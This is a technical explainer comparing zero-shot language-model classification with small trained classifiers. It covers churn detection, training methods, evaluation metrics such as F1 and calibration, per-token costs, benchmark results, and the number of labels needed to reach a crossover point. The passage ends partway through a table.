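# Zero-shot classification with large models versus small bespoke classifiers: cost, performance and who captures the value

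## The ways to build a classifier, and what each one costs to set up and run

Text classification assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set. For example, an email provider sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a shop marks its reviews as positive or negative. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses x for the input text and Y = {y₁, …, y_M} for the set of allowed labels, and the classifier returns one member of Y.

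A bespoke classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of a single task and used only for that task. In zero-shot classification, a developer gives a general model a description of the labels but no labelled examples. A bespoke classifier takes human work to set up but very little computing to run. Zero-shot classification can start the same day, but it usually requires running a much larger model on every text.

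A telecom company may want its chatbot to detect when a customer announces a cancellation, so that a member of staff can step in. The industry calls the loss of customers churn. Abbet, M'hamdi and colleagues (2018) published a collection of such chatbot messages in German and English in *Churn Intent Detection in Multilingual Chatbot Conversations and Social Media*. Weisser and Lukassen (2026) ran many kinds of classifier on the English part in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*. One of the English messages, which names two competing Swiss operators, reads "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt".

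### Labels and the rule behind them

The two labels here are churn and not churn, and the right one depends on the brand. The message is churn for Swisscom but a new customer for Salt. Weisser and Lukassen count 36 messages whose label changes with the brand. Other labels are just as hard to guess from the word "churn". "I'm not a fan of swisscom" is not churn, because the writer complains but doesn't mention leaving. "I want to know more infos about Swisscom" is churn when no brand is given, because the annotators then labelled it from the point of view of the customer's current provider, which the message does not name, and treated interest in another operator as a warning.

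A labelling rule is a convention for settling such cases. Weisser and Lukassen's rule counts a message as churn for a brand if the customer intends to leave it, cancel or switch away, or is seriously considering doing so. Moving to the brand, complaining and asking questions do not count. To build a bespoke classifier, a company has people apply the rule to messages and trains a model on their decisions. With a zero-shot classifier, someone has to put the rule into words or rely on the label's name to convey it.

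### Routes that need labelled messages

In the oldest approach, a programmer writes rules by hand, such as "if the message contains 'cancel', flag it", without using examples or a language model. Jurafsky and Martin call such rules fragile. This one would also flag a message from a customer who has to cancel a technician's visit.

Most developers therefore start from a training set, a collection of texts that people have already labelled. For the Swisscom collection, participants wrote messages in a game-like chat window and a second person confirmed each label. A company with real chat logs would have its staff read and label them. If two people each spend 15 seconds on each of 2,000 messages, the work takes about 17 hours in total. If the company wants to find cancellations and only one message in a hundred announces one, those hours yield about 20 examples.

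The simplest way to use a training set is to count words. The program turns each message into a list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, which record how often each entry occurs. Weisser and Lukassen counted single words and word pairs, so that "from swisscom" is an entry of its own. They gave rare entries more weight than common ones (a scheme called TF-IDF) and added the brand as an extra entry. A method called logistic regression then multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up together with a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

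z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for "switch", 0.6 for "want to", −0.3 for "salt" and zero for all other entries, and b is −1.2. With plain counts, the Swisscom message scores 1.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the classifier labels the message as churn.

Training finds the weights. They start at zero, which gives every message a probability of 0.5. For each labelled message, the algorithm compares the predicted probability with the true label (1 for churn, 0 for not churn) and shifts each word's weight to reduce the error, in proportion to the error and the word's count in the message. If the first message is labelled churn and contains "switch" once, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight of "switch" by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The algorithm repeats this over the whole training set many times. The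 weights are then fixed, and classifying a new message takes a few additions.

A sum this simple cannot distinguish the brand a customer is leaving from the one they are joining. Let m be the contribution of the words in the Swisscom message, including b, and let the extra brand entry contribute s when the brand is Swisscom and t when it is Salt. To get both labels right, m + s must be above zero and m + t below it, so s must be larger than t. The reverse message, "I want to switch from Salt to Swisscom", requires t to be larger than s. No set of weights can satisfy both conditions, however many messages the company labels. A developer can get round this by adding a combined entry, for example one that equals 1 only if the brand is Swisscom and the text contains "from swisscom", but someone has to think of that entry first.

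Sentence embeddings replace the word counts with numbers that reflect some of the text's meaning. They come from an encoder, a language model like BERT that turns text into numbers but does not write text, and usually has well under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). BERT produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word in its context, but no separate vector for a whole sentence. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) fine-tuned BERT, which means they trained the existing model further on examples of a particular task, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Weisser and Lukassen used a small encoder of this kind to convert the brand and the message into 384 numbers, and fed these to logistic regression in place of the word counts. They left the encoder unchanged and used the labelled messages only to set 384 weights and a constant.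 "Terminate my contract" and "I want to cancel" have no word in common, but their vectors should be close together, so a labelled example of one helps classify the other. For each new message, the company's computer runs the encoder once and does a short sum.

The third trained route uses the labelled messages to adjust the encoder as well. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure for the original BERT, which has about 100 million parameters. BERT first learned to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, using some 3.3 billion words of ordinary text. A special marker stands in front of every text, and the encoder computes 768 numbers for it that represent the whole message. A small added layer, the classifier head, turns these into a probability for each label, which for two labels takes 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights. Training on the labelled messages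 sets those weights and usually also adjusts the last few layers of the encoder. Because every word's vector, including the brand's, depends on all the other words, such a model can in principle learn the difference between "from Swisscom" and "to Swisscom" without a hand-made entry. Classifying a message then takes one pass through all 100 million parameters.

### Routes that need none

Encoders can also classify without any labelled messages from the company, using entailment, also called natural language inference. The model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. To classify the Swisscom message, the developer makes it the premise and writes the hypothesis "The customer wants to leave Swisscom". If the probability is above one half, the label is churn. For Salt, the developer changes the company name in the hypothesis. With more than two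 labels, the developer writes a hypothesis for each and picks the label whose hypothesis has the highest probability.

*Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how to build such a model. The training data combined about 885,000 premise–hypothesis pairs from existing entailment collections with 51,731 texts from 28 ordinary classification datasets. Each of those texts appeared twice, once with a hypothesis for its correct label and once with a hypothesis for a randomly chosen wrong label. One training run for the smaller of two encoder sizes took about five hours on a single graphics processor. People had labelled the data once, for other tasks, and every later user of the model benefits from that work.

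The telecom company still has to write the hypotheses. Laurer and colleagues recommend simple everyday language and warn against complicated academic definitions, so a long labelling rule is hard to fit into a hypothesis. The computing also grows with the number of labels, because the encoder has to process the message again for each hypothesis. This is manageable with two labels, but a chatbot that must distinguish 77 kinds of request needs 77 passes per message.

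A prompted language model is a general text-generating model that is told in plain words which labels to choose from. Weisser and Lukassen gave theirs the full labelling rule, the brand and the message, and asked for the probability of churn as a single number between 0 and 1. The model processes all of this input for each message, then generates its answer one piece at a time. A large model can have thousands of times as many parameters as BERT. But the company can change the task by editing the prompt. To also flag customers who ask for a cheaper plan, for example, it would add a sentence, whereas a bespoke classifier would need new labelling and training.

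*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses "zero-shot" only for prompts that contain an instruction and no worked examples, and "few-shot" for prompts that also contain examples, typically between 10 and 100. The model's parameters stay the same in both settings, but a few-shot prompt needs some labelled messages.

Zero-shot classification is older than large language models. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, called it dataless classification. They represented both the text and the name of each label as a weighted list of Wikipedia articles and chose the label whose list was closest to the text's. They expected the method to struggle with categories whose definition is very specific and differs from Wikipedia's. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, criticised later work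 for mostly covering topics and often training on some of the labels before testing on the rest. They proposed a stricter definition, under which the developer never uses labelled data for any of the labels, and introduced the entailment method as a general way to meet it. Brown and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a text generator with 175 billion parameters, and argued for using instructions because fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) added instruction tuning, now a standard step, in which developers train a language model on many existing datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions.

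Zero-shot classifiers have since become more varied. The benchmark *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) distinguishes four families: entailment models, prompted language models, embedding models and rerankers. Embedding models compare the vector of the text with the vector of each label description. Rerankers, which come from search engines, score how relevant a label description is to a text.

Since September 2026, companies have also been able to rent a decision model, which takes a text and a fixed-choice question and returns a probability for each allowed answer in one pass, without generating text (Rafe and Das, 2026, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*). The first was TypeSafe's Jev, and within two months about 17 vendors offered one.

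### How to tell whether a classifier works

Developers can't judge a classifier on the messages it was trained on, because it may have memorised them. They therefore set some labelled messages aside as a test set and use them only for the final measurement. Often they also keep a development set for choosing between versions. When labelled data are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. The same message occurs with several brands in Weisser and Lukassen's data, so they kept all copies of a message in the same part to avoid testing a classifier on messages it had seen in training.

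A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled messages for training, but the company still needs a test set of its own labelled messages to know how often the model is wrong.

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of messages with the right label. It misleads when one label is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages announce a cancellation. A program that always answers "not churn" is 99% accurate and finds none of them. Now suppose a real classifier flags 80 messages and 60 of these are cancellations. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are right, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cancellations found, is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

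F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one case it is sure of. Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. In this example, the "not churn" label has an F1 of 0.997, so the macro F1 is 0.83. Macro F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight, but an easy common label can still raise the average above the score for the label that matters, as it does here.

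A company that wants to act automatically on the cases a classifier is sure of, and pass the rest to staff, needs to know whether the classifier's probabilities are reliable, which F1 does not measure. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If it labels 50 messages with 80% confidence and 40 of the labels are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. For example, if 54 of 60 answers at 95% confidence are right (90%), and 24 of 40 answers at 70% confidence are right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

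Good calibration is of little use without a decent F1. In the example with 100 cancellations in 10,000, a program that gave every message the same 1% probability of churn would be perfectly calibrated but would never single out a customer to call.

### What the company pays for

The main expenses of a bespoke classifier come before it handles its first customer message. Someone writes the labelling rule, people label examples, and a developer trains the model, tests it and connects it to the chatbot. Some of this work has to be repeated whenever the products, competitors or labels change. Running the finished model can be very cheap. Weisser and Lukassen ran both of their trained classifiers on an ordinary laptop processor.

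Providers of hosted language models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate rates for input and output. On 19 November 2026 the list price of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. If the labelling rule and the customer's message total 300 tokens and the answer is 15 tokens, one decision costs 300 × 2/1,000,000 + 15 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.00075 dollars, or 75 cents per thousand messages. Most of that cost comes from sending the same rule with every message. Adding 20 worked examples of 15 tokens each would raise the total to 1.35 dollars per thousand messages. Models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer use more output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens.

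A company can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may run and fine-tune subject to the licence, and operate it on its own machines. It then pays for hardware and staff instead of tokens, even when the chatbot is idle.

At 75 cents per thousand, a company with 10,000 messages a month would pay 7.50 dollars, and hardly anyone would label 2,000 messages to save that. With 100 million messages, the bill is 75,000 dollars a month, and the labelling looks trivial by comparison. The break-even volume is somewhere in between, but it only matters if the two kinds of classifier work about equally well. So the choice depends on which is more accurate on a given task and which is cheaper at a given volume. If the cheaper one is good enough, the saving could go to the company that runs the chatbot, the vendor of the model, or the customers of both.

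## Benchmark comparisons of zero-shot language models with trained classifiers

Researchers compare zero-shot language models with trained classifiers by running both on the same labelled test set. In most comparisons published up to December 2026, the trained classifier is more accurate, often by 10 points or more. Language models match or beat trained classifiers on some tasks, mainly those where the labels are self-explanatory, the training data contain very few examples of a class, or the answer depends on world knowledge.

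### Early comparisons

Researchers who expect language models to outperform trained classifiers often cite Gilardi and colleagues (2023), *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. The paper compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, who label texts online for a small payment per item, not with a classifier trained on careful labels. The introduction to *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) cites it for performance on a par with human annotators, and in the next paragraph cites other work in which language models fall well short of fine-tuned classifiers. Both can be true, because a language model can make fewer mistakes than hurried workers and still make more than a small model trained on thousands of good labels.

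Trained classifiers beat prompted large language models in most comparisons. In their literature review in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) report that Bucher and Martini (2024) found fine-tuned small models beat larger ones such as ChatGPT, even on a task with few categories. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024) reached a similar result when they compared prompted large models with fine-tuned small ones on 16 datasets. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) cites both studies for this pattern and adds a case from German climate news, in which a BERT model trained on thousands of examples and given one sentence of context beat a language model that had the whole article and eight examples in its prompt.

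Benchmark results have always been mixed. Thelwall and Yang also describe a 2025 test in which GPT-4 needed no fine-tuning when there were only about three categories. They suggest that some of the disagreement between studies is due to luck, because the margins are often so small that the choice of test items can determine which model scores higher.

### A test on terrorism records

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) is one of the most detailed recent comparisons. It uses the Global Terrorism Database, which describes more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. The database's coders assigned each attack to one or more of nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping or "unknown". The training set held 170,623 attacks from before 2017, and the test set held later ones. Meher drew 2,000 test events and gave six general models a prompt that listed the nine types and asked for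 a probability for each, with no worked examples. For accuracy, an event counts as right only if all nine yes-or-no decisions are right. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all nine labels before computing F1, so common labels dominate it.

| Model | Kind and release date | Accuracy | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Trained encoder, pretrained on conflict texts | 79.7% | 0.831 | 0.708 |
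| Confli-mBERT | Trained encoder, built on ModernBERT (December 2024) | 75.8% | 0.797 | 0.580 |
| ConflLlama | Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter language model | 72.9% | 0.759 | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zero-shot, December 2025 | 65.9% | 0.730 | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Zero-shot, October 2025 | 61.0% | 0.664 | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Zero-shot, December 2025 | 56.5% | 0.665 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Zero-shot, September 2024 | 51.9% | 0.555 | 0.371 |
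| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot, July 2024 | 31.3% | 0.348 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Zero-shot, June 2024 | 31.1% | 0.334 | 0.215 |

The best zero-shot model is seven points less accurate than the weakest trained one and 14 points less accurate than ConfliBERT, which has only 110 million parameters. Meher concludes that no zero-shot model matches any fine-tuned model. That holds for accuracy and micro F1 but not for macro F1, on which Gemini 3 Flash beats Confli-mBERT and comes within 0.01 of ConflLlama. Hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults make up only 1.7% of the labels in the full test set but a third of the weight in macro F1. Confli-mBERT reached an F1 of 0.37 on hijackings after training on 613 of them, while a general model has some knowledge of what a hijacking is without being given any examples.

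The scores also vary by category. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95, as good as the trained models, because words like "explosion" and "detonated" make the category obvious. On the "unknown" category, the three commercial models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the two trained encoders scored 0.65 and 0.61.

### What trained models learn from the labels

The coders labelled an attack "unknown" when a report gave them too little information to choose between the other types, but the label doesn't specify how little is too little. A trained model can learn this from 6,485 examples. In the full test, ConfliBERT recognised 55% of the unknown cases. These make up more than a tenth of events, so this category could account for up to six points of the 14-point gap between ConfliBERT and Gemini 3 Flash.

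A labelling rule determines what counts as "unknown", just as one determines whether a complaint about a phone company counts as churn. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) looked for such rules across many tasks. They replaced the methods in 24 language-technology conference papers with a decision model that chose answers from the label definitions alone. On 34 test sets, the replacement scored lower than the original. They attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name leaves out, and four to very large sets of labels. In one hate-speech dataset, the annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave the label to 150 test posts, while the decision model gave it to 85.

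These attributions are rough. A language model drafted them and one of the two researchers checked them, but the model and the researcher agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Šuppa and Kopčan therefore tested the explanation by writing conventions into the prompt, which raised the score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Stating conventions helps, but a few sentences recover only a small part of what training on examples provides.

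For 17 of the papers in the same collection, Šuppa and Kopčan list the scores of the paper's own method, usually a model trained on the paper's labels, and of a prompted language model on the same test set. The paper's method scores higher in 15 cases, ties in one, and trails by 0.1 points in the other. The median gap is 17 points on scales that run to 100. These results overstate the general advantage of training, because researchers who publish a new method seldom choose tasks on which a prompt would beat it, and because Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately picked 15 of their 24 papers as hard cases.

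Smaller studies from 2026 agree on the direction, though not on the size of the gap:

- In *SHELF* (2026), an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters sorted documents into 21 Library of Congress classes after training on 37,795 examples. Its macro F1 was 0.889, against 0.586 for the best of four zero-shot models.
- *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) is about why a scientific paper cites another. On one dataset the weakest of five training runs of an encoder scored 0.639 and the best prompted result was 0.617. On a second dataset the trained encoders led by 0.083 to 0.094.
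- In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder sorted Reddit replies to misinformation into belief, fact-check and other. It beat every zero-shot model, mostly because it was better at recognising belief, but its own macro F1 was only 0.62.
- Fine-tuned Turkish encoders came out best on three-class sentiment in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026).
- Meinert and Koufakou (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, compared a Llama model with published results for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of emotion datasets. The zero-shot model was consistently worse. Adding examples to the prompt improved it substantially on several datasets, but not on all.

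Model size makes little difference once models are trained on labelled examples. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, trained models of many sizes to sort patents into five classes. An encoder with 149 million parameters reached a micro F1 of 0.852, and a fine-tuned language model with 7.2 billion parameters reached 0.853.

### Where language models draw level or lead

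In *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to predict which tasks suit which kind of model. They used six two-class datasets and trained four encoders of 100 to 125 million parameters on 70% of each. For zero-shot classification, they prompted Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) on Chinese texts and Llama 3 8B (April 2024) on English ones. For the three hate-speech datasets, they added the best GPT-4o (May 2024) results from an earlier paper. They also tried a hybrid, in which a small classifier learns from the numbers inside the language model as it processes the text. The scores below are F1 × 100, and the encoder and hybrid columns show the best of the models tested.

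| Dataset | Trained encoder | Classifier on the language model's internal numbers | Prompted 7–8B model | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.4 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| The same, with emoji substitutions | 84.9 | 78.5 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| The same, with sound-alike words | 84.7 | 76.4 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0 | 92.4 | 81.7 | – |
| Malicious code | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 | – |
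| True and false statements | 75.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | – |

The encoders win or tie on the first five datasets. Writers who disguise hate speech with emojis or sound-alike words do so in regular ways, and a model trained on examples can learn these patterns even when an outsider would not understand the disguise. Zhang and colleagues call such tasks pattern-driven. Judging whether a statement is true requires factual knowledge, and a training set of ordinary size covers only a small fraction of the facts that a new statement might involve. A language model has learned many of them from its pretraining text, and the prompted Llama beat the best encoder by about 10 points on this task. Zhang and colleagues recommend language models for such knowledge-driven tasks and for texts that need deep semantic understanding.

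That recommendation rests on a single dataset, and the datasets were sorted into types after the scores were known. The hybrid column also complicates it, because the classifier that scored 90.0 on true and false statements had learned from labelled examples too. The language model led the encoders because of the knowledge it held, and labels still added almost four points.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable broad result for zero-shot models. It compares nine language models with existing fine-tuned encoders, counted as one entry, on 14 test sets in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. GPT-5 (August 2025) had the best average rank across the test sets at 2.29, followed by GPT-4o (August 2024) at 2.36, the fine-tuned encoders at 3.21 and Gemini 2.5 Flash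 (2025) at 3.50.

Whether zero-shot language models match trained classifiers depends on the task. In classifying parliamentary speeches by sentiment (three labels), most language models matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 labelled sentences, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small DeepSeek model were consistently worse. The encoders beat most of the language models at classifying web pages by genre (eight labels) and news articles and speeches by topic (17 and 22 labels), even though the genre encoder had only 1,772 training texts. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, because annotators use "negative" in roughly its ordinary sense, while the topic and genre schemes follow specific guidelines.

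The speech topic encoder was trained on about 30,000 texts labelled by GPT-4o, and the news topic encoder on 15,000 texts labelled by a language model. The topic tests therefore partly compare language models with classifiers trained on language models' labels, and they can't show how a classifier trained on as many human labels would perform. Small test sets also weaken the genre comparison in the South Slavic languages, where each set has 80 texts.

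Language models can also outperform trained classifiers when training examples are scarce. *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of conflict events in the Horn of Africa, has very few training examples for its class of climate-related security risks. The best trained model, T5, never predicted that class, and most of the language models did much better on it. Over all classes, the two kinds of model performed about equally, with an F1 of 75.3 for zero-shot Llama 3 and 74.8 for T5.

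### Images

Zero-shot classification of images became practical in 2021, when Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained a model called CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image and a text that describes it get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the label whose sentence has the vector closest to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a trained classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. CLIP did poorly on specialised tasks such as finding tumours in tissue samples or classifying satellite pictures.

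Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and other general models from 2024 and early 2025 on standard vision tasks, including classifying ImageNet photographs. None came close to the best specialised model on any task, although they were better at recognising what is in a picture than at judging depth and shape. A general model may still be good enough for a company that sorts ordinary photographs into everyday categories. The case for training a classifier is stronger for medical or industrial images because, as with text, the categories depend on distinctions that few captions on the internet mention.

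### How strong the zero-shot side was

These results depend on the zero-shot models and prompts that the researchers chose, and many chose old or small models. *Best of Both Worlds* dates from October 2026 and uses GPT-3.5. In the South Slavic comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average rank of 8.79 out of 10, against 2.36 for GPT-4o, so a study that tests only GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to what a company could buy now. Zhang and colleagues ran open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Meher used commercial vendors' cheaper models rather than their strongest.

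Newer models help more on some tasks than on others. In the South Slavic comparison, GPT-5 barely outperformed a version of GPT-4o released a year earlier. Greater ability helps a model follow a subtle text or a long instruction, but it doesn't provide information about how a particular group of annotators decided borderline cases.

Comparisons with trained classifiers also depend on the type of zero-shot model. Aarab compared 38 zero-shot models on 22 English datasets. The best reranker had an average macro F1 of 0.72, the best prompted language model 0.67, the best embedding model 0.62 and the best entailment model 0.60. The benchmark includes no classifier trained on the tasks, so it can't show whether trained classifiers perform better. The reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored six points higher than Qwen3-8B, a general language model with about the same number of parameters. The largest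 language model in the benchmark had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest commercial ones.

*Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) used only entailment models, the weakest of these four groups, for zero-shot classification. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.85 in detecting biased news sentences, while the best entailment model reached 0.63 and the other three performed at chance. A good prompted model might have narrowed that gap.

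Zero-shot models also did much better on some tasks than others in Aarab's benchmark. The best score was 0.92 on sentiment but only 0.51 on emotions, where one of the two datasets has 32 labels.

Prompts are often minimal. Meher's prompt listed the categories and asked for probabilities, and Meher expects better instructions and worked examples to raise the scores. In *SHELF*, changing the prompt settings moved one model's macro F1 by more than 0.4, and the best prompt differed between models. Putting the text into the chat format the models were trained on doubled or tripled the average score. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), performance improved markedly with the first few examples and levelled off at around 25 to 50, though someone has to label them.

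The trained classifiers are often modest as well. The encoders in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* scored well below the best published system for the same data, an ensemble with a macro F1 of 0.762. The best prompted result was 0.617. A quick prompt and a quickly trained encoder may be close to what a small company would build, but comparing them does not show how well either approach can perform.

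Test-set contamination favours the zero-shot models. Most public datasets have been online for years, so a language model's pretraining data may include the test items and their labels. Aarab left out models whose documentation lists the benchmark's datasets as training data, but warns that undocumented overlap may remain. Contamination can't explain why trained classifiers win, since it would have helped the language models. It could explain some of the ties and some of the language models' wins. In the South Slavic comparison, only the sentiment test sets were public, and sentiment was also the task on which language models did best. A test with new labels can show whether such results come from contamination or ability.

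### Tests with models from 2026

Baral, Nepal and Basnet ran such a test in October 2026, in *NEPSEE*. Two people independently labelled sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. The researchers trained nine encoders on 2,235 of the sentences and compared them with prompted language models on 479 others. With three classes (negative, neutral and positive), the best encoder, NepBERTa, had a macro F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.896 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.891 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.882 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The language models' lead is too small to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. The labels were new, so no model could have memorised them, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for the good sentiment scores in the South Slavic study.

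With five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude scored 0.838 and the best encoder 0.734. The difference is statistically significant but comes entirely from the rare classes. The training data contained only 14 sentences with the plain label "strongly negative" and 43 with "strongly positive", and the encoders hardly learned to recognise them. Claude and NepBERTa had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 86.2% and 86.3%. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale with the terrorism records, where Gemini 3 Flash beat Confli-mBERT on macro F1 but was well behind on accuracy. So a company that mainly wants to catch a rare kind of message has more reason to try a language model than one would think from accuracy alone.

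The Nepali test also left out the hardest cases for a zero-shot model. The two annotators drew the line between neutral and positive differently. One called 1,934 sentences positive, and the other called 906 of those neutral. Baral and colleagues removed all 1,704 sentences on which the two disagreed about polarity. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the borderline sentences. On those, a classifier trained on one annotator's labels could have learned where that person drew the line, while a prompted model could only have guessed.

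Visa's researchers tested frontier models on a task at the opposite extreme, where the meaning of the words helps very little. The task in *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) was to find a very rare class of payment, which the company does not disclose, from hundreds of fields per transaction. The researchers measured recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of these rare payments a classifier catches while wrongly flagging no more than a set fraction of ordinary ones. On 10,000 transactions written out as text, every zero-shot frontier model had a recall of 0.00%. Newer generations were generally better at the task overall, but not at this false-positive rate.

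A prompted model can score exactly zero if it gives its highest probability to too many ordinary payments. Suppose the limit allows a classifier to flag 10 ordinary payments, and the model gives its highest probability to 50 of them. Then no threshold lets it flag anything without breaking the limit, even if it also gave that probability to every payment of the rare class. To do better, a model has to make fine distinctions between a few suspicious payments and the many ordinary ones, and for that it needs data on how often each combination of merchant, amount and product has gone wrong before.

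Visa has that information in billions of labelled transactions. Its existing bespoke model found 37.5% of the rare payments within the limit. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model from 2024, on the same data, and it found 38.3%. The two models combined found 45.9%.

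## How many labelled examples a bespoke classifier needs

Visa has billions of labelled examples, but most companies start with none and have to work out how many a bespoke classifier needs to become more accurate than a zero-shot model. In published experiments the number ranges from about 30 to more than 14,000.

### The learning curve and the crossover point

A learning curve shows how a classifier's error on a fixed test set changes as the training set grows. The error usually falls steeply at first and then flattens out. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026), a comparison on data in tables rather than texts, describes the curve with a formula:

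error(N) = a × N^(−b) + c

N is the number of labelled examples, and c is the error that remains however many examples people label. The numbers a and b set how much error there is to remove and how fast it falls. A zero-shot model uses no labelled examples, so its error e is a horizontal line. The crossover point is the number of labelled examples at which the curve meets that line:

N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b)

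If e is no higher than c, the bespoke classifier never catches up.

The invented figures below show what moves the crossover point. The classifier's assumed error on an ordinary task is n^(−0.5) + 0.05, where n is the number of examples per label. The first term is twice as large for a subtle labelling rule, which takes more examples to learn.

| Situation | Zero-shot error | Examples per label at the crossover | Total for 2 labels | Total for 150 labels |
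|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 15% | 100 | 200 | 15,000 |
| Ordinary task, stronger zero-shot model | 10% | 400 | 800 | 60,000 |
| Subtle rule, missing from the prompt | 30% | 64 | 128 | 9,600 |
| Subtle rule, stated in the prompt | 15% | 400 | 800 | 60,000 |

In the second row, the zero-shot model makes a third fewer errors and the classifier needs four times as many labels. A subtle rule is harder for the classifier to learn, but the classifier can still overtake the zero-shot model with fewer labels if the zero-shot model isn't given the rule.

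On the tabular data, the classical model overtook the best language model within the available labels in 86% of the comparisons, and in 48% it was already ahead at the smallest training size. Even after a bespoke model overtakes a ready-made one, its lead can stay small. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluates OpenAI's ready-made model for finding personal data in text, which scored an F1 of 0.464 on synthetic medical texts. A fine-tuned encoder scored 0.358 with 100 examples, 0.444 with 500 and 0.473 with 1,000, so it overtook the ready-made model somewhere between 500 and 1,000 examples. The full training set raised its score only to 0.477.

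### Experiments with language models from 2023 and 2024

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained encoders on growing parts of eight datasets, from 10 examples up to the full set. They compared them with general models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that about 100 labelled examples are enough on average. Their results for the best model of each kind vary a great deal:

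| Task (dataset) | Labels | Examples needed to beat zero-shot prompting on average | The same, allowing for variation between runs | Examples needed to beat prompts with worked examples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
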